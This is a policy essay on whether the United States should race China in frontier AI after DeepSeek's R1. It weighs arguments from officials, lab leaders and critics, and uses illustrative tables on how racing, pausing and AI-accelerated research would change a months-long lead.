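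In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable 5 in early 2027, and Zhipu's chief, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos, which has about the same ability as Fable 5, between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. If none has done so by the end of that range, China will have been behind for more than 14 months, longer than Epoch AI's highest figure for the gap in 2023–2025.

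## The case for racing after DeepSeek

On the evening of 27 January 2025, hours after Nvidia's shares had fallen by 17%, President Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also thought it might be good news, because American companies could "hopefully" find the same cheap method instead of "spending billions and billions" (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). Six months later his administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

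The administration had chosen most of its policy of racing China before it paid any attention to DeepSeek, so fear of DeepSeek can't explain most of that policy.

### Whether R1 changed American policy

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1, according to Transformer. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan.

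Investors panicked about R1 four days later. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the administration seemed as surprised as investors were. According to The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’*, Trump mentioned in his "wake-up call" speech that he had repealed Biden's rules the week before.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, then used R1 to defend the repeal. He said Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

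Some observers expected DeepSeek to push policy away from deregulation. The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote on 30 January that R1 called the administration's hands-off approach into question, since lawmakers and companies were asking for tighter chip controls and clearer federal standards. *America's AI Action Plan* came out on 23 July, almost exactly on the schedule set in January, and one of its headings is "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". Its first sentence, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Officials therefore cited R1 in support of a deregulation policy they already had.

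R1 may have influenced some smaller decisions. According to the reference article *AI Action Plan*, the plan encourages open-weight models and asks CAISI to check whether Chinese frontier models repeat the Communist Party's messages. Both ideas make more sense once a Chinese company has released an open model that millions of people want to use, but the timing is the only evidence that R1 influenced them. The restriction on H20 chips, another possible response to DeepSeek, lasted only from April to July.

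The administration also did things that are hard to fit into a single plan to race. On the day of the speech Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that this was "in clear tension" with the drive to build American data centres.

Officials disagreed about what winning the race meant. Biden's advisers had worried about losing a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so selling American chips abroad could count as progress, though someone who fears a Chinese AGI would call the same sale a disaster.

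### What the companies asked for

On 21 January 2025, one day after R1's release, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He had been making the argument for years and is very unlikely to have written it in response to R1.

In March, AI companies sent the White House their suggestions for the action plan. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, including in every proposal. The company cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright rules on training data.

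*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic warned that a shortage of electricity might force American developers to move abroad and, unlike most of its competitors, also campaigned for strict chip controls. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but the ban never became law.

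Technology companies had used this argument long before DeepSeek. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, and in 2024 opponents of a Californian safety bill said it would "let China take the lead on AI". R1 made such warnings more believable because people could now try a Chinese model for themselves.

R1 also seems to have changed what some companies did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and Meta reportedly set up four teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built its model. R1 therefore had a clearer effect on competition between companies than on the government's strategy.

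### Why a short lag might make racing urgent

The simplest argument for racing after R1 is that a country with a lead of only a few months shouldn't waste any of it. Vice President Vance worried that if the United States paused to work on safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later ordered the military to adopt AI quickly and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want.

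Amodei made a more careful version of the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1 came out. He thought three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. If the two countries were level, he argued, each would keep developing AI whatever the danger, because it has so much economic and military value. The United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner had made the same point with the same figures in 2024.

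Amodei accepted that China would "jump ahead" if the United States alone slowed down. But he saw two ways for the United States to extend its lead, which were to speed up or to hold China back with export controls. He preferred to rely on controls as much as possible because, unlike speeding up, they don't reduce the time for safety work, though he admitted that the plan might fail. His argument favors a long lead, and it supports going faster only when there is no better way to get one.

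The two-year lead in Amodei's argument didn't exist. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models were about five months behind in the middle of 2026, so a six-month pause could have used up the whole lead. Anyone who accepts his reasoning has to show that the United States can make its lead several times longer, which it did not do in the 18 months after R1.

### What the winner does next

The same short lag can also be used to argue against racing. If China will have the technology a few months later whatever happens, the United States spends a lot to gain very little. Trager told Meyer that investors sold their shares in January 2025 because they thought a fast follower could "capture a lot of the gains". If they were right, it isn't worth spending ten times as much to be first, though he added that nobody yet knew whether they were.

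Gwern asked supporters of a race what the winner would do in the year or so before its rival caught up. It could hack China's AI projects to sabotage them, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes. It could also license the technology to China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until Chinese AGIs arrived. Gwern doubted that an American government would choose the violent options, and the peaceful ones don't preserve the lead. He thought the Manhattan Project's leaders should have faced the same question once they knew that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the United States.

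Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), reach a similar view in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI doesn't have one. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They write that officials who want that should say so and let the public debate it.

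They also argue that knowledge about AI is "leaky", so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek used R1 to help train smaller models based on Meta's Llama, and Meta then studied DeepSeek's methods. Their main example is o1, which came out four months before R1 and showed every other lab that reasoning models worked.

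Like Gilli and Gilli, and for much the same reasons, Arbel and Tokson accept that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have given their makers leads of decades. They think o1 moved the contest away from computing power, where the United States was strongest, and towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. Their account describes early 2025 better than late 2026, when Moonshot was searching abroad for chips to train its next model.

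Abiri criticizes one use of the race argument, the claim that a country should give up safety rules to win. He says this makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down noticeably, and being first adds more to a country's security than careless deployment takes away. His title refers to what happens when every country reasons this way and all end up with fewer safeguards.

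He thinks the evidence already refutes the first assumption. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages are as uninformative as Stanford's later figure of 2.7%. He also cites a general-knowledge test on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3, but by then the leading models were close to the maximum score. The lag in months is better evidence for his view. Between 2023 and 2025, it never exceeded 14 months.

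As Abiri acknowledges, even a short lead would be worth a sacrifice if the leader could do something decisive with it. His conclusion therefore depends more on the third assumption than on the first.

A lead of a few months may be hard to use in practice. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work. He cites reports that officers planned operations against Iran in 2026 with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If approval takes a year and China is seven months behind, Chinese developers will have an equally good model before American officers can use theirs. The military could approve models faster in an emergency, but the delay shows that a lab's lead does not automatically give its country the same lead.

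Critics of racing also fear that it will prompt China to race when it otherwise might not. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 even when they were short of chips. But Chinese officials talk about AI as a competition too. Abiri notes that in 2023 they dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance, apparently to help their own industry.

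### A lead of seven months

An invented example shows what each part of the argument depends on. Suppose that without a race, the American leader would reach some important capability in month 36 and a Chinese follower would reach it seven months later. The leader can race and get there 12 months sooner, or pause for six months to work on safety.

| What the leader does | How the follower responds | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Lead |
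|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races nor pauses | Stays 7 months behind | Month 36 | Month 43 | 7 months |
| Races | Copies each advance after 7 months | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| Races with much more computing power | Needs twice as long to copy | Month 24 | Month 38 | 14 months |
| Pauses for 6 months | Advances independently | Month 42 | Month 43 | 1 month |
| Pauses for 6 months | Can only copy the leader | Month 42 | Month 49 | 7 months |

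If the follower only copies, racing doesn't lengthen the lead. Both countries get the capability a year sooner and have a year less to prepare for it. Arbel and Tokson have this case in mind, though the leader is still as far ahead as before.

Racing helps if the extra computing power makes the leader harder to follow. In that case the lead doubles to 14 months, although the follower arrives five months earlier than it would have without a race. The leader could then pause for six months and arrive in month 30, eight months ahead of even an independent follower, which would be a version of Amodei's bargain. This depends entirely on the assumption that more computing power lengthens the lag. In early 2026 American labs had at least ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, yet the lag was not much more than five months, though it might have been even shorter if the American labs had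 had less.

How much a pause shrinks the lead depends on how the follower makes progress. An independent follower keeps working during the six-month pause and closes six months of the seven-month gap. A follower that can only learn from the leader's models has nothing new to learn from, so the pause delays it by six months too. In that case, China would seem to be catching up for a while, because Chinese labs would still be copying models released before the pause, but the gap would open again when the leader resumed.

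Real Chinese labs are somewhere in between, because they learn a good deal from American outputs but also do their own research. If a six-month American pause delayed them by three months, they would arrive in month 46, and the American lead would fall from seven months to four.

The more China relies on American models, the less ground the United States would lose to China by pausing. This is awkward for people who say both that China relies on stolen American progress and that the United States must not slow down. They could still hold both views by arguing that China would quickly become independent if it had to.

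### If AI speeds up AI research

Supporters of racing can reply that a seven-month lead may be plenty if the lead is in the ability to do AI research. Amodei gave this reason for thinking that a temporary lead might last.

In the example, suppose that reaching the capability makes research three times as fast. By the time the follower reaches it in month 43, the leader has made progress that would have taken 21 months at the old speed. What happens next depends on how well the follower can use the same capability and how long the faster progress lasts.

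| After the follower reaches the capability | Gap in month 43 | Gap in month 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries work three times as fast | 21 months of ordinary progress | 21 |
| The follower has fewer chips and works only twice as fast | 21 | 33 |
| The speed-up ends once a country has made those 21 months of progress | 21 | 7 |

In the first case, the follower is still seven calendar months behind, but those months contain three times as much progress as they used to. In the second, the leader keeps pulling away because AI researchers run on chips and the leader has more chips. In the third, the follower makes up the lost ground by month 50.

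Arbel and Tokson expect something like the third case. They say that returns usually diminish in technology, that models improve more slowly than the computing power behind them grows, and that progress will eventually depend on hardware and electricity, where China may have an advantage. They conclude that unless self-improvement has exponential returns, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because it holds only if the speed-up fades. If both sides keep a steady threefold speed-up, the follower moves as fast as the leader but never recovers the ground it lost.

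Even a gap of 21 months might not be decisive. For a seven-month lead to be worth the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought decisive in the industrial era, technology in general would have to progress about 50 times as fast as it did then. A threefold speed-up in AI research falls far short of that, because new weapons also have to be tested and manufactured. However, a country may gain something important, such as the ability to break into a rival's computers, without defeating the whole world.

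On that narrower point, the evidence from 2026 supports the view that short leads are valuable. Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the best American models on general tests, but it did far worse than they did when the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability.

The advantage may not have lasted long, even among American companies. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, it offered it only to selected customers because the model was so good at hacking. Graylin says newer tests soon showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was just as good.

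None of this measures how much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026. The steady lag doesn't rule out a large speedup, because in the first case above the lag stays at seven months while the gap triples. A better test would compare how quickly a lab's researchers finish similar projects with and without its latest unreleased model. If each new model cut that time sharply, a lead of a few months would be worth more than it was when DeepSeek released R1.

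### The price of safety rules

A government might accept that the lead matters and still doubt that safety rules endanger it. Scott Alexander argues this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He writes that the main American safety bills would have required the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

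He guesses that the tests might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that it might cost to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that the real figure was probably nearer 1%, mostly because of delay, staff and added complexity. He allows another 1% for the rules that campaigners might ask for next. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best before the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards.

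Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, a 2% rise in costs shortens a one-year lead by about three days (log₁₀(1.02) × 12 months) and a two-year lead by about six days.

By comparison, he cites an estimate that selling China good Nvidia chips could reduce the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. On the same conversion, that would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months. He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, wanted to sell the chips.

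The weak point in Alexander's argument is that he treats delay as a small part of the cost of regulation. A company with more money can pay for extra tests, but it can't use that money to make up lost time. A rule that stopped work on the next model for a month would take a month off a seven-month lead, however many chips the company owned. The bills Alexander discusses wouldn't stop work on new models. A rule that only postponed a model's release would set the company back less than it seems, because the company could use the model itself in the meantime, and a follower that learns from its outputs would have to wait too.

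Alexander's argument therefore holds for the laws that companies were fighting in 2025, and it strongly supports Abiri's doubt that safety rules slow developers much. It doesn't show that the US could pause for long without losing much ground to China. Alexander doesn't claim that it does, and he notes that even the campaign group Pause AI wants a pause that binds China as well.

Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that California's law makes companies explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that safety campaigners want chips that report their location, which would make smuggling harder.

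### Planning for a rival that is close behind

In March 2025, six weeks after R1, the proposal *Superintelligence Strategy* rejected a dash for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had recently paid for the advertisement about winning an AI war. They warned that if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They hoped the threat of sabotage would restrain everyone, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does.

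The plan assumes that China is capable enough to notice what American labs are doing and interfere with it. In a reply published the same month, the RAND strategists Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas the plan would require a country to attack first, based on a guess about how close its rival was to success.

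The length of the lag affects that guess. China can wait if it expects to match an American system within a few months, but it has more reason to act if it expects to be far behind at the moment that matters. Arbel and Tokson fear that a country in that position might prefer to strike with the weapons it already has. In the example above, only a race with much more computing power lengthens the lead, and a 14-month lead would also give China the strongest reason to interfere.

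### Slowing down with China close behind

In 2026 some critics of racing called for leading developers to slow down, citing China's short lag as one reason. Arbel and Tokson include "measured pacing of frontier development" among the policies that become possible once governments stop thinking about a finish line. They also want international agreements on military AI. Since they believe any lead is temporary, they see little point in taking large risks to protect it. They would still support American chipmaking and electricity generation, because they think a modest lead is useful.

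They don't say how much a slower pace might shrink the lead. If a six-month pause cut it from seven months to one, as it would against a follower whose progress doesn't depend on the leader's, many people who agree that the lead is temporary would still object to the pause.

Graylin has a bigger problem, because he thinks the lag is only two to three months, shorter than either Epoch AI or CAISI found. If Chinese labs kept advancing independently, a six-month American pause would leave the United States three to four months behind. But he doesn't propose that the United States pause alone. He wants both countries to focus first on using existing AI, and to work together on superintelligence later, when they understand the risks better. He also expects sensible safety rules to put the United States at little disadvantage, since China already regulates its AI companies heavily.

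A joint pause would avoid the loss. If both countries in the example stopped for six months, the leader would arrive in month 42 and the follower in month 49, the same months as if the follower could only copy. It would be hard to get China to agree and to check that it complies. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that, as far as he knew, Beijing had shown little interest when American officials tried to discuss AI safety. He thought only very strong evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to stop. By 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer.

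American labs' new defences against distillation could make an agreement more necessary. As long as Chinese developers depend on the outputs of American models, a pause in the United States slows them down too. If the defences force Chinese developers to make more of their own discoveries, they may fall further behind at first, but an American pause will then slow them less.
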